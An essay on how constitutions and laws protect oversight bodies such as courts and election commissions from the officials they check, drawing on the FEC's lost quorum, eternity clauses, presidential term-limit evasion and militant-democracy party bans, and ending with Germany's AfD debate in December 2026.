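# How to protect oversight bodies from those they oversee: party bans, unamendable rules, staggered terms, supermajorities, veto points and sunset clauses

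## The problem: a check can be disabled by those it checks

States set up oversight bodies, such as courts, auditors, regulators and election commissions, to find and correct abuses. The term also covers private evaluators with the same task. The people these bodies check have a reason to get rid of them, and often appoint their members, approve their budgets or write the laws that govern them. Constitutions and laws therefore contain protective devices, which are rules meant to protect an oversight body from those it checks. These include fixed terms that end at different dates, decisions that need two thirds of the votes, constitutional clauses that cannot be amended, bans on parties hostile to democracy, and laws that expire unless the legislature renews them.

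### A commission without a quorum

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces campaign finance law in the United States. It has six seats, no party may hold more than three of them, and the statute requires four votes for any serious decision. On 1 May 2025 its membership fell below four. After that, it could not investigate suspected violations, issue fines, write rules or hold public meetings, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026). In April 2026 it told a federal court that it had too few commissioners to authorise a defence in a lawsuit against it (FEC, *Notice of Lack of Quorum*, 2026).

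President Donald Trump named nobody to the empty seats for more than nine months. He chose two Republicans in February 2026, but a year after the shutdown began, the Republican-controlled Senate had not scheduled a hearing for them. Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report of 2 December 2026 that the gap had reached 19 months, that dozens of complaints would probably be dismissed, and that the president was among those with pending cases. An earlier gap lasted 262 days, according to The Fulcrum's *Campaign watchdog agency can reopen*, and was a record when it ended in May 2020.

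Congress has repealed nothing, and campaign finance law stays in force during such a gap, as Garrett (2025) explained for the Congressional Research Service. The Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. One step that led to the gap is disputed. Senator Alex Padilla's *Padilla, Schumer, Colleagues Blast Trump for Nominating Only Republican Commissioners* calls the president's dismissal of the commission's Democratic chair in early 2025 illegal. The senators make a weaker charge about the nominations, that an all-Republican slate breaks with precedent and with what Congress intended. A president who does not nominate and a Senate that does not vote are plainly acting within their powers.

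The four-vote rule began as a protection, because it keeps either party from using the commission against the other. It is also why three vacancies were enough to halt enforcement.

### Capture and entrenchment

The FEC is idle, which is different from being captured. A captured oversight body steadily serves those it should be checking, whether politicians or an industry. A captured commission would keep meeting, clear its patrons' friends and perhaps fine their rivals. From outside, it might look healthier than the FEC does now.

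Entrenchment means making a rule, an office or a group's hold on power harder to change than ordinary law or an ordinary election would allow. Most protective devices are forms of entrenchment, so the arguments about entrenchment apply to them. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs, 2015) distinguishes entrenchment from mere survival. Entrenchment occurs when a present majority wants a change and something blocks it. Laws against murder don't meet this test, because they last through nearly universal support. The paper notes a second possible test, whether a rule is now harder to change than it was to create. On that test even the United States Constitution might not qualify, since its adoption also took more than a simple majority.

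Their main distinction concerns means. Formal entrenchment works through the legal rules that govern change itself: who may vote, where district lines run, how large a majority a repeal needs. Functional entrenchment leaves those rules alone and makes change politically hard. It is tempting to suppose that the formal kind protects rules and the functional kind protects groups, but either can do both. A gerrymander is formal and keeps politicians in their seats. Social Security, the American public pension, has no legal shield against repeal. What it has is a large, organised body of pensioners whom the programme itself turned into a political force, as Franklin Roosevelt had hoped. (Levinson and Sachs allow that it may also simply be popular.)

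They describe three functional methods. A government can strengthen its allies or weaken its opponents. In 2011, Wisconsin's Republicans cut the bargaining rights of public-sector unions, which support Democratic campaigns, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. A government can also change who belongs to the political community, for instance through immigration law, or move a decision to an institution friendlier to its side.

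That last method should worry anyone who designs oversight bodies. A coalition that expects to lose the next election can hand its favourite policies to an agency full of sympathisers and call it independent. A body with excellent formal guarantees can also weaken because nobody with power cares to defend it.

### Four ways to disable a check

An attacker can change the body's rules, change its people, cut off its money or information, or ignore its rulings.

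The most visible way to disable a check is to change the rules. When India's Supreme Court struck down laws as unconstitutional, parliament regularly responded by amending the constitution, and Austria's parliament did the same. Elster, in *Ulises revisitado*, considers both practices legal but still violations of constitutionalism. Romania's constituent assembly went further in 1991 and wrote the power to set aside constitutional court decisions into the new constitution.

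Changing the people on an oversight body takes less effort. In the FEC case, vacancies and time were enough. An attacker can also add seats and fill them, force early retirements, or just influence which official handles which file. Elster points out that some courts assign judges to cases by lot so that a justice minister cannot pick judges he can rely on in delicate cases.

Cutting an oversight body's budget or withholding information from it is even less noticeable. An auditor who cannot see the accounts still holds office, as does a regulator whose budget covers only a tenth of the inspections it once made. Legislatures vote on budgets regularly, so they have repeated chances to cut funding without repealing any law.

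Ignoring a ruling requires no vote. Levinson and Sachs remark that politicians can override even a clear legal prohibition or court order if they accept the political consequences. Sánchez-Cuenca (1997) argues more generally in *Institutional Commitments and Democracy* that rules, unlike physical barriers, stop holding once enough people believe they no longer hold. The other protections all depend on someone being willing to obey the rules.

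Since these routes have much the same result, blocking one may only lead the attacker to use another. Life tenure for judges doesn't protect their court's budget, and a constitutionally guaranteed budget does little for a commission with no members. Governments also combine the routes, as Hungary's did after 2010. Anyone who claims that a device protects a body should therefore say which attack it protects against.

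### May one legislature bind the next?

An old objection to entrenching protections for oversight bodies is that one legislature cannot bind the next. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, held that acts of Parliament which limit later parliaments do not bind them. The United States Supreme Court took the same view in 1879, when it allowed Ohio's legislature to move a county seat that it had earlier "permanently established". The Court reasoned that every legislature has the same power to repeal that its predecessor had to enact. Levinson and Sachs collect the reasons scholars give for this view: later legislators know more than earlier ones, circumstances change, and a majority with extreme aims would do far more lasting damage if it could entrench its laws. That last reason gives supporters of oversight grounds to hesitate too.

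The objection to constitutions concerns later generations. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how the consent of the governed fits with a convention that pre-empted later consent, and why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people now. Thomas Jefferson wanted regular conventions to revise the constitution, an idea James Madison strongly opposed.

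Because a legislature cannot bind its successors, the US Congress can pass an ordinary law to abolish any regulator that rests on a statute. Congress has tried to bind itself by statute on other matters, with poor results. In 1985 it passed an act promising a balanced budget by 1991. It rewrote the schedule in 1987, and Sánchez-Cuenca reports that the deficit in 1991 was $265 billion.

The standard reply is that people may bind themselves now against a weakness they expect later, which is called precommitment. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Spinoza compared him to kings who instruct their judges to disregard any royal command that breaks established law. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) quotes the passage. Jon Elster, a Norwegian political theorist, had already done much to spread the idea with *Ulysses and the Sirens*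 (1979), which presented independent central banks and periodic elections as ways for a society to bind itself.

Elster later took much of this back. His *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000) credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with the remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster finds that too stark, but nearer the truth than his old view. His Spanish essay gives the reasons. A majority in a constituent assembly binds the minority. It may also want to bind future majorities, since 51 percent who expect to lose their lead can require 67 percent for repeal. The French constitution of 1791 barred the king from bringing troops within about 60 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. Louis XVI, who had massed soldiers around Versailles in July 1789, had no part in making that rule. Apart from international lenders and the like, nothing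 outside a society holds it to its own constraints, and constraining a people too tightly can provoke the revolt the constraints were meant to prevent.

Some of the idea survives. The Czech parliament of 1992 kept the executive, which depended on parliament's own majority, away from the central bank, and Elster accepts this as real self-binding. He also separates the question of why a restraint came about from the question of what it does. A rule that one faction forced on another can still have good effects. That seems to me the only footing on which most oversight bodies can stand, 

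since their authors were nearly always binding somebody else. Elster is frank about its limits, too. Framers can guard against a sudden passion but hardly against a permanent one. Bulgaria's constitution of 1991 gave ethnic minorities the weakest protection among Eastern Europe's new constitutions, by his account, because the assembly shared the hostility towards Turks that made protection necessary.

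### The same lock on a captured body

The effects of protecting an oversight body depend on who controls it. In *Ulysses Unbound*, a magazine essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) describes a question he likes to ask his students: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? The sailors had met Ulysses while he was sane, and they knew when the Sirens would start singing. Citizens who see a court strike down a popular law have no such help. The court may be sound and resisting a dangerous government, or captured and obstructing an honest one, and its ruling takes the same legal form in either case.

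The rule that stops a government from dismissing an honest election commissioner also stops the next government from dismissing a crooked one. Sánchez-Cuenca writes that giving an agent more autonomy makes the delegation more credible but also makes the agent more likely to use its power against whoever granted it.

Elster finds this problem in central banks. A board that is safe from politicians may become disastrously rigid, or care more about its standing among other central bankers than about the public. He suggests letting a supermajority of the legislature remove it. That is sensible, but it works only where decent governments can assemble such a majority and predatory ones cannot, and a vote count does not distinguish the two. Better drafting does not solve the problem either. If a clause allows the removal of only captured officials, someone must decide who they are, and whoever decides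 becomes the next target for capture.

### Four questions for every device

Any of these devices can be misused, so it is useful to compare their particular strengths and failures. Four questions help make that comparison, and the FEC's four-vote rule can serve as a test case.

- Who can switch it off? In the FEC's case, a president who makes no nominations or a Senate majority that confirms nobody. Neither needs the other's help.
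- How long does it delay an attacker? Delay is worth something if an election or a court case may intervene. Here it lasts only until enough commissioners leave.
- What does it do once the body is in the wrong hands? On this the rule does rather well, because a party that controls three seats still cannot act alone.
- How can someone abuse it? Anyone with a complaint pending gains from a standstill, and some of those people may have influence over the appointments.

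These questions matter for artificial intelligence because one prominent strategy for governing it depends on repair. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI's risks are hard to establish before deployment, and that policy should build resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Its proposals include protecting the free press and other foundations of democracy, requiring reports of adverse events, shielding whistleblowers, and having several regulators instead of one. A society with these protections can still notice and respond to most harms. A harm that disables the bodies that notice and repair problems is worse in kind, because later harms then go uncorrected too. The institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also by Narayanan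 and Kapoor, argues that resilience needs competent everyday policymaking, and that decades of accumulating veto points have hobbled it in the United States. Veto points are people or bodies whose refusal is enough to stop a change, and many protective devices are veto points. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reported that two members of Congress took a request about artificial intelligence to the Federal Election Commission in July 2026. The commission had by then been unable to write a rule for fourteen months.

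## Constitutional provisions that cannot be amended

A government with enough votes can amend the constitution to remove an oversight body's protections. Some constitutions try to prevent this with unamendable provisions, also called eternity clauses, which the constitution's own amendment procedure may not change. On paper, no protection is stronger, since even a unanimous parliament cannot lawfully change what these clauses cover.

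The usual model is Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's 1949 constitution. Two thirds of each chamber can amend most of the Basic Law, but Article 79(3) bars amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' part in making federal law, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. If someone entitled to sue challenges an amendment, the Federal Constitutional Court checks it against this list and declares it void if it conflicts, however large the majority that passed it.

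The drafters wrote Article 79(3) with the Enabling Act of 1933 in mind, which let the Nazis dismantle the Weimar Republic in legal form. They did not expect a clause to stop the next dictator. Thomas Dehler, who became West Germany's first justice minister, hoped only that it would deny him the mask of legality. In the article's first seventy years, the court struck down no amendment under it. The clause may have deterred bad amendments, or perhaps nobody with two thirds of the votes wanted one. In an early case directly concerning oversight, the court in 1970 upheld, by five votes to three, an amendment that allowed parliament to replace court review of secret wiretaps with review by bodies of its own choosing.

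Articles 1 and 20 of Germany's Basic Law do not mention auditors or election commissions, so their independence is protected from amendment only if judges treat it as part of the rule of law. Romania's 1991 constitution explicitly bars amendments to the independence of the judiciary.

Unamendable provisions have become more common in new constitutions. In *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, Yaniv Roznai (2017) counts them in 17 percent of the constitutions written between 1789 and 1944, 27 percent of those from 1945 to 1988, and 53 percent of those from 1989 to 2013.

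### Unwritten limits

India's constitution does not declare any provision unamendable, but in *Kesavananda Bharati v State of Kerala* (1973) seven of the Supreme Court's thirteen judges held that parliament may amend any article but may not alter the constitution's "basic structure", a phrase that does not appear in the text. The case arose because parliament wanted to redistribute land and had been amending the constitution to remove obstacles. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government responded by passing over three judges from the majority when it chose the next chief justice. In 1976 parliament declared its amending power unlimited, and in 1980 the court struck down that declaration. *On Yaniv Roznai's Theory of Substantive Unamendability* (Acar, 2017) notes that the doctrine was unwelcome at first but gradually gained acceptance, especially after the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Gandhi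 jailed opponents and censored the press.

Colombia's Constitutional Court reached a similar position, holding that Congress may amend the constitution but only a constituent assembly may replace it. In 2005 the court upheld an amendment that allowed President Álvaro Uribe a second term. His supporters then proposed a referendum on a third, which the court blocked on 26 February 2010 (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020, *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*). The judges voted seven to two that the procedure was defective, but only five to four that a third term would replace the constitution.

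The court's reasoning was partly about appointments. The officials who check a Colombian president serve terms timed so that a president in office for the normal period cannot choose most of them. Twelve years in office would have allowed Uribe to choose most of them. He stepped down, although some reports had put his approval at 90 percent.

### The argument from delegation

It is odd to call an amendment unconstitutional when it followed the prescribed procedure. Once adopted it has the same rank as the rest of the constitution, and a later rule normally overrides an earlier one of equal rank. Roznai's answer has four steps:

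1. A people makes its constitution by an act that no earlier law governs. The French revolutionary writer Emmanuel Sieyès called this constituent power, and contrasted it with the powers that a constitution creates, such as those of parliaments and courts.
2. The power to amend comes from the constitution, so whoever holds it holds it by delegation. It is greater than ordinary legislative power and smaller than the people's own.
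3. A delegate may not use a mandate to destroy what the mandate rests on. Amenders must therefore respect the limits written in the text and also some unwritten ones, because they may not abolish the constitution or its basic principles.
4. The people's original power stays free. They can replace the whole constitution, unamendable parts included.

If this is right, a court that voids an amendment is defending the people against their own agents, and the complaint that judges are overruling democracy is much weaker.

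The idea that amenders are mere delegates is open to doubt. Roznai himself sets out the opposing argument that amenders can rewrite every other public power and produce law of the same rank as the original constitution. The prevailing American approach treats amendment as the people acting for themselves. Roznai concludes that the amending power is one of a kind, and in *The Spectrum of Constitutional Amendment Powers* he proposes that the more an amendment procedure resembles the people deciding directly, the fewer limits should bind it.

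Rwanda is a hard case for Roznai's scale, which gives referendums the most freedom. In 2015 an amendment to let President Paul Kagame stay in office, potentially until 2034, passed both chambers and then a referendum, with 98.9 percent in favour. On Roznai's scale, that vote deserved unusual deference. Such a scale will tend to favour the presidents best placed to win referendums, including those who control the press and the police.

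The rule that a delegate may not destroy the constitution's basic principles works only if someone can identify those principles. Acar doubts that a constitution built on compromise has a single identity to protect. India's framers had compromised between socialists and defenders of private property, so in 1973 it was unclear whether property belonged to the basic structure. In 1978 parliament removed it from the list of fundamental rights. Acar also observes that the people who supposedly instructed the delegate keep changing, which was Jefferson's complaint about binding later generations. Some constitutions never came from the people at all, such as Turkey's 1982 constitution, which contains unamendable clauses and came out of a military coup.

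The people's unlimited original power, which is meant to reassure anyone worried about unamendable provisions, is the weakest part of the theory. Acar objects that nobody can say how to invoke this power, because by definition it stands outside the law. Roznai holds that the people can exercise it only democratically. Democratic exercise requires free speech and equal participation, so the supposedly unlimited power has limits, and someone must judge whether a given assembly respected them.

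In practice, the person who claims to speak for the people is often a president. Rafael Correa of Ecuador lacked the votes in Congress to amend the constitution, so he called a referendum on a constituent assembly and got a new constitution. But Versteeg and colleagues find that such assemblies are risky for presidents. Robert Mugabe's assembly produced Zimbabwe's first presidential term limits, and Álvaro Uribe of Colombia left office rather than try an assembly.

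There is still a good argument that unamendable provisions are coherent. It is less useful for deciding who should enforce them, and Roznai accepts that a country might leave enforcement to political institutions.

### Repealing the lock first

Article 79(3) has an apparent gap because it does not list itself among the provisions it protects. A two-thirds majority in parliament could repeal it in one amendment and abolish the independence of the courts in the next, following the prescribed procedure both times.

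Portugal's 1976 constitution, written after the revolution that ended a long dictatorship, put fifteen subjects beyond amendment, among them collective ownership of the main means of production. After the country joined the European Communities in 1986, its politicians found the ownership rule inconvenient and rewrote the list by ordinary amendment. Garlicki and Roznai (2019), in *Introduction*, a survey that opens a set of articles on Europe, cite a Portuguese scholar's verdict that the constitution's identity changed for the better. That is probably right, but the revolutionaries had protected democracy in the same list as their economic programme, and the method used to remove the programme would work equally well against the rest. Albert (2010), in *Constitutional Handcuffs*, goes further and concludes that absolute entrenchment undermines the participation that gives constitutional government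 its meaning.

Lawyers disagree about whether it is lawful to repeal an unamendable clause and then change the provisions it protected. Preuss (2019), in *The Eternity Clause*, takes Portugal as a sign that it may be, and notes the opposing view that a clause open to repeal would have no purpose. The delegation theory supports the opposing view, since it implies that delegates cannot remove the limits that bind them.

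The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross set out the puzzle behind this in 1969. Article 88 of Denmark's constitution says how the constitution can be amended. Suppose Denmark uses Article 88 to replace that article with an easier procedure. The new rule is valid only because the old rule authorised it. But the old rule allows amendment only by the old procedure, while the new rule allows it by another. The argument for the new rule therefore has a conclusion that contradicts its premise, and Ross held that no valid inference can do that. He also thought that a rule cannot meaningfully refer to itself, so Article 88 could not govern its own amendment.

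His solution was an unwritten norm above the constitution that requires people to obey the authority set up by Article 88 until that authority names a successor, then to obey the successor, and so on. A common reply is that there was never a contradiction, because the old procedure applies only until the change takes effect, when the new one replaces it.

Neither answer helps someone drafting an unamendable provision. If amendment rules can transfer their authority to successor rules, logic does not stop amenders from removing Article 79(3) before changing what it protects. The drafter might add a sentence making Article 79(3) itself unamendable. That sentence would either have to refer to itself, which Ross considered meaningless, or need another sentence to protect it, and so on. A court can end this regress by ruling that the unamendable clause also protects itself, which is how most German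 constitutional lawyers read Article 79(3).

### A clause needs a court

The Honduran constitution of 1982 had about the strictest term limit in the world. A president could serve only one four-year term. No amendment could change this, and anyone who advocated changing it could lose public office and citizenship. In 2009 the army removed President Manuel Zelaya on the suspicion that he wanted to stay in office.

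In April 2015, the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court set the ban aside after a former president and fifteen members of Congress petitioned it. The judges held that the ban violated the rights to free expression and political participation under human rights treaties older than the constitution, and that when norms conflict, judges must apply the one most favourable to the person. Congress had replaced four of the chamber's five judges in 2012, when Juan Orlando Hernández was president of Congress. Hernández was president of Honduras by the time of the ruling, and he won a second term in 2017.

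Colombia's term limit held without an unamendable clause, while Honduras's fell despite an elaborate one, mainly because of who sat on each country's court.

El Salvador's constitution also forbids amending its rule on alternation in the presidency. In May 2021 the legislature, which President Nayib Bukele's party controlled, dismissed all five judges of the constitutional chamber. Their replacements ruled that September that he could run for a second consecutive term. In January 2025 the legislature completed a change to the amendment procedure. Until then, one legislature had to approve an amendment and the next had to ratify it after an election. The change let a single legislature do both with a three-quarters majority. On 31 July 2025 the legislature used the new procedure to allow indefinite re-election and to lengthen the presidential term from five years to six, by 57 votes to 3.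 The clause on alternation did not delay these amendments, because no court remained that would enforce it.

Israel has no single written constitution and no general unamendable provision. It has Basic Laws, and its parliament, the Knesset, can change most of them by a simple majority. In July 2023 the governing coalition amended one of them to stop courts from striking down government decisions as extremely unreasonable. Judges had used that power six months earlier to block a minister's appointment. On 1 January 2024 the Supreme Court voided the amendment by eight votes to seven. Twelve of the fifteen judges accepted that the court may review Basic Laws in extreme cases.

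With this ruling, the court preserved a working check and also protected its own powers. Two of the eight judges in the majority had already retired and were finishing pending cases, so a delay of a few months could have reversed the result. In March 2025 the Knesset passed a law giving politicians more say in choosing judges.

An unamendable clause may fail even when a court is willing to enforce it. Niger's constitution made its presidential term limit unamendable, and in 2009 the Constitutional Court relied on that clause when it ruled against a referendum to keep President Mamadou Tandja in office for three more years. Tandja dismissed the judges, appointed others, ruled by decree and held the referendum anyway. Unions joined street protests, the West African regional bloc suspended Niger, and the United States and the European Union froze aid. The army overthrew Tandja in February 2010.

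Courts can also use the doctrine against the checks it should protect. Nicaragua's Supreme Court did so in 2009, with reasoning close to Roznai's. The original 1987 constitution had no presidential term limits, and a 1995 amendment added them. The judges held that those who amend a constitution cannot override those who made it, which left Daniel Ortega free to run again.

Courts have misjudged the threat in other ways. In 2009 the two largest Czech parties agreed on an early election to end a political crisis, and passed a one-off constitutional act to hold it. The Constitutional Court annulled the act under the clause protecting the essential requirements of a democratic state. Even some supporters of judicial review of constitutional acts thought the decision rash, and the court has since used the clause less boldly. In Bulgaria the Constitutional Court blocked much of a judicial reform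 in 2003 by reading the protected parts of the constitution very broadly, and critics accused the majority of shielding a corrupt judicial elite. Preuss concludes from the Czech experience that no country should rely on one institution to guard its core values, and that the clause is safe only while most politicians and most of the public share those values.

### How often the clauses work

By the end of 2015, 19 of the 57 national constitutions in Europe and post-communist Central Asia banned some amendments outright. Courts rarely rule on whether an amendment is valid. The political scientist Michael Hein collected 153 such decisions made by European courts between 1945 and 2016, about two a year for the whole continent. Until recently, European courts that voided amendments for their content had some written rule to rely on. Garlicki and Roznai identify a Slovak ruling of January 2019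 as the first in Europe to void an amendment for violating an unwritten core of the constitution. The amendment provided for security vetting of judges, so the court was defending the judiciary.

Presidential term limits are a better test because anyone can see whether a president has left. Versteeg and colleagues studied 234 occasions in 106 countries when a president's final term was due to end, from 2000 to August 2018. They found 60 attempts to get around the limit and sorted them by main strategy.

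| Strategy | Attempts | Succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 60% |
| Have courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 33% |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 100% |
| Delay the election | 3 | 100% |

No president simply ignored the constitution. China's government routinely disregards the constitutional guarantee of free speech, yet it still amended the term limit before Xi Jinping's second term ran out. A clear numerical rule forces the president to act openly, which gives opponents something to organise against.

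Unexpected resistance from opponents stopped twelve of the fifteen amendment attempts that failed. In Paraguay and Burkina Faso, crowds set fire to the legislature. In Malawi, a proposal to abolish the presidential term limit fell three votes short, and by the time the president tried again, churches, donors, business leaders and former allies opposed him. Colombia's court was the only one that stopped a president from staying on. Courts played a part in 30 percent of the successful attempts, usually by approving them.

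These figures probably understate what term limits and hard amendment rules achieve, since presidents who expect to lose don't try, and their restraint isn't counted. The figures may also overstate how well popular resistance works, since it is more likely to succeed where the president is already weak. Still, one court victory in eighteen years is weak evidence for unamendable provisions, which depend on courts. Courts in Kenya have since won a partial victory. In 2021 the lower courts invoked an unamendable basic structure to stop a package of amendments that the president had promoted. In 2022 the Supreme Court rejected that doctrine but still stopped the package, because the president had used a procedure reserved for ordinary citizens.

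In *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy*, Suteu (2024) argues that unamendable provisions are most open to misuse in the countries most likely to adopt them, fragile democracies that hope to set a lasting course. Drafters there use the clauses as bargaining chips, or write one group's idea of the nation into them, and judges then enforce that idea against its rivals. She illustrates the argument with a handful of countries, so her evidence cannot show how common the problem is. The mechanism is plausible, though, and the problem is worse when a populist movement is strong enough to write a new constitution. Garlicki and Roznai warn that such a movement can add eternity clauses of its own, which its successors would then have to break or evade.

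A less absolute rule may be more effective. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a limit that makes them leave office for one term than one that bars them for life, because they can hope to return. Their rivals also have a term in which to gain strength.

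## Militant democracy and party bans

A party ban keeps a party that would attack the courts or end free elections from winning office, whereas an unamendable provision limits a government already in power. Party bans rest on militant democracy, the doctrine that a democracy may restrict the political rights of those who would use them to abolish it. The political theorist Schupmann sees it as a design that connects limits on political rights, unamendable provisions, and a constitutional court with final authority. Under this design, the court has to decide who democracy's enemies are, although it is one of the bodies they would attack.

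### Loewenstein's argument

Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer of Jewish descent, emigrated to the United States after the Nazis took power. The argument of his *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937) runs roughly as follows:

1. Fascism has become an international movement, so no democracy can dismiss it as some other country's problem.
2. It is a technique for taking power more than a set of ideas. It works on emotions, through uniforms, marches and intimidation, and argument alone will not defeat it.
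3. The technique depends on democratic rights. Fascists use free speech, free assembly and seats in parliament to build the organisation that will abolish them.
4. Democracies allow this because they insist on giving the same rights to everyone, including people who mean to end those rights.
5. Even democratic constitutions let a government suspend rights during a siege, and Europe's democracies are now virtually under siege.
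6. They may therefore ban fascist parties and militias and restrict their members' rights before they win.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth step, which is also its weakest because a siege ends, whereas a law against extremist parties usually stays in force. Loewenstein also never set out which values justify the restrictions, a common criticism according to Croce's *Democracy constrained or militant* (2024). He was candid about the means, which he also called "authoritarian democracy", according to The Loop's *Democratising militant democracy?*.

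The Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy before Hitler, was less passive than the fourth step suggests. It banned the Nazi party after the failed putsch of 1923, and Hitler refounded the party in 1925. In April 1932 the government banned the party's stormtroopers, but a new chancellor lifted the ban two months later. Weimar's leaders had the legal powers they needed but were unwilling to keep using them.

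Loewenstein's *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (1937) presents Finland as its first success story. The nationalist Lapua movement had pushed for a law against communists in 1930. After its supporters staged an armed rising in 1932, the government used the same law to ban the movement. Its followers founded a new party within months and won 14 of the 200 seats in the next parliament, but Finnish democracy survived.

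### Who decides who the enemy is?

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist, had rejected this kind of rescue in 1932. He argued that nobody can prove a political ideal true, so everyone's opinion must count equally and the majority must decide. If the majority turns against democracy, he reasoned, a government that stays in power by force is no longer democratic. He thought democrats should stay loyal to their flag even when the ship is sinking. Kelsen knew the risks to oversight bodies, having designed Austria's Constitutional Court and served on it until a constitutional reform ended the judges' tenure in 1930.

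But Kelsen's argument is about majorities, and the Nazis never won one in a free election. Their best result was about 37 percent, in July 1932, so banning them then would not have defied the will of most Germans. In 1955 Kelsen made a second argument, which also applies to smaller parties. He argued that banning a party in advance assumes its supporters will never change their minds, while taking part in elections tends to soften rigid doctrines. That is sometimes true, but it doesn't help if the party wins first.

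The political theorists Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman object on different grounds that a vote cannot settle who may take part in politics, because someone must first decide whose votes count. A judge or an official therefore has to identify the enemy without democratic authority, and the two theorists consider that choice unavoidably arbitrary. They also expect exclusion to spread to more and more groups.

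Europe's record offers some support for this. The political scientists Angela Bourne and Fernando Casal Bértoa surveyed party bans in 37 European democracies between 1945 and 2015. With Turkey included, the largest group of banned parties was the 21 that represented a national minority or a region, such as Kurdish and Basque parties, rather than fascist or communist parties. In nearly all these cases the state alleged links to violence or an extremist ideology. Some of those allegations were sound, but the governments making them had an obvious interest in keeping their territory together.

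Defenders of militant democracy have tried to narrow judges' discretion. Alexander Kirshner, an American political theorist, starts from the premise that even anti-democrats have a legitimate claim to take part in politics. In his view, the state may restrict them only as far as needed to stop them from violating other people's political rights. It should also accept that each ban wrongs someone, and work to bring the people it excludes back into politics.

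Bastiaan Rijpkema, a Dutch legal philosopher, builds on a 1936 lecture by the jurist George van den Bergh. Voters can undo almost any mistake at the next election, but not a decision to abolish elections. On this view, democracy is valuable because it can correct itself, and a state may ban a party only if the party threatens the regular elections, open party competition and free speech that self-correction needs. Wanting to leave the European Union or end immigration would not be grounds for a ban.

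Rijpkema's answer is the most useful of these for oversight, because oversight bodies exist to find and correct mistakes. It makes the judge's choice less arbitrary by supplying a standard, but it doesn't settle who should apply that standard, and a captured court can cite it as easily as an honest one. The standard is also hard to apply to a party that promises to keep holding elections while it fills the courts and the election commission with loyalists. In *Political party bans*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Baraník (2025) notes that even the most radical parties have stopped announcing that they want to overthrow democracy.

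### How Germany bans a party

Article 21 of Germany's Basic Law declares a party unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' behaviour show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic order, or to endanger the country's existence. The Bundestag, the Bundesrat (the chamber of state governments) or the federal government may apply for a ban, as may a state government if the party operates only in that state. None of them has to apply, however strong the evidence. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can impose a ban, and at least six of the eight judges on the responsible panel must agree. The court then dissolves the party and forbids successor organisations, and the party's members of parliament lose their seats.

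Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has banned two parties in its 75 years, as Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) recounts. The first was the Socialist Reich Party, a successor to the Nazis, which had won 11 percent of the vote in Lower Saxony in 1951. The government applied for the ban that November, and the court ruled 11 months later.

The case against the Communist Party began in the same month but lasted almost five years. The party had won 5.7 percent of the vote in the 1949 national election, but by the time it was banned in August 1956 it had lost all its seats in the Bundestag. The judges ruled that a party could be unconstitutional even if it had no prospect of achieving its aims. In 1968 communists founded a new party with nearly the same name, and the authorities allowed it to operate.

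Two attempts to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party, failed for different reasons. In 2003 the case collapsed because intelligence agencies had paid informants among the party's leaders. Four of the seven judges then sitting wanted to continue, but six votes were needed. The Bundesrat tried again in 2013. In January 2017 the court found that the NPD wanted to abolish the democratic order and that its ideology resembled Nazism. It still refused the ban because it saw no concrete and weighty evidence that the party could succeed. The NPD had about 6,000 members and no seats in any state parliament.

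With this ruling the judges gave up their 1956 position. A party can now be banned only if it has some real prospect of reaching its aims, whether through elections or by intimidating people, though its success need not be likely. The change protects small parties from bans they have done little to deserve, but the state must wait until a party has that prospect before banning it.

### Too weak to ban, then too strong

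A party weak enough to ban easily may not need banning, but waiting until it is dangerous may let it grow too large to ban. The Centre for European Reform's *Political bans may be legal, but they are unlikely to save democracy* (2025) similarly argues that bans work best where citizens trust their institutions, which is also where bans are least needed.

A ban can help only when a party has enough support to pose a real threat, but not too much. If its support is too high, no one is willing to apply for a ban, or so many citizens would reject the ruling that the ban does more harm than the party. The procedure also takes time, so a fast-growing party can outgrow this range while the case is still in court. The party in the 1952 case was within it. The 2017 ruling narrowed the range by raising the minimum level of support without changing the maximum.

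Half of the 52 party bans that Bourne and Casal Bértoa analysed were against parties with at most one or two percent of the vote. Another seven were against former ruling parties of fallen regimes, and 14 were against parties large enough to affect elections or coalitions. Of those 14 parties, only Turkey's Welfare Party had come first in a national election, and it lost power under pressure from the army. No established European democracy has banned a party that was leading the national polls.

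### The AfD in December 2026

Germany may have to decide whether to ban the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party founded in 2013. The AfD won the state election in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026 and came within three seats of an absolute majority. The state parliament is scheduled to vote on a premier on 8 December. If the AfD's candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, wins the votes of a few members of other parties, he will become the first AfD politician to lead a state government. The party is also well ahead of Chancellor Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats (CDU) in national polls, according to the Reuters report *Germany's AfD in push to appoint 1st-ever state premier in Saxony-Anhalt* (Chronicle.lu, 2026).

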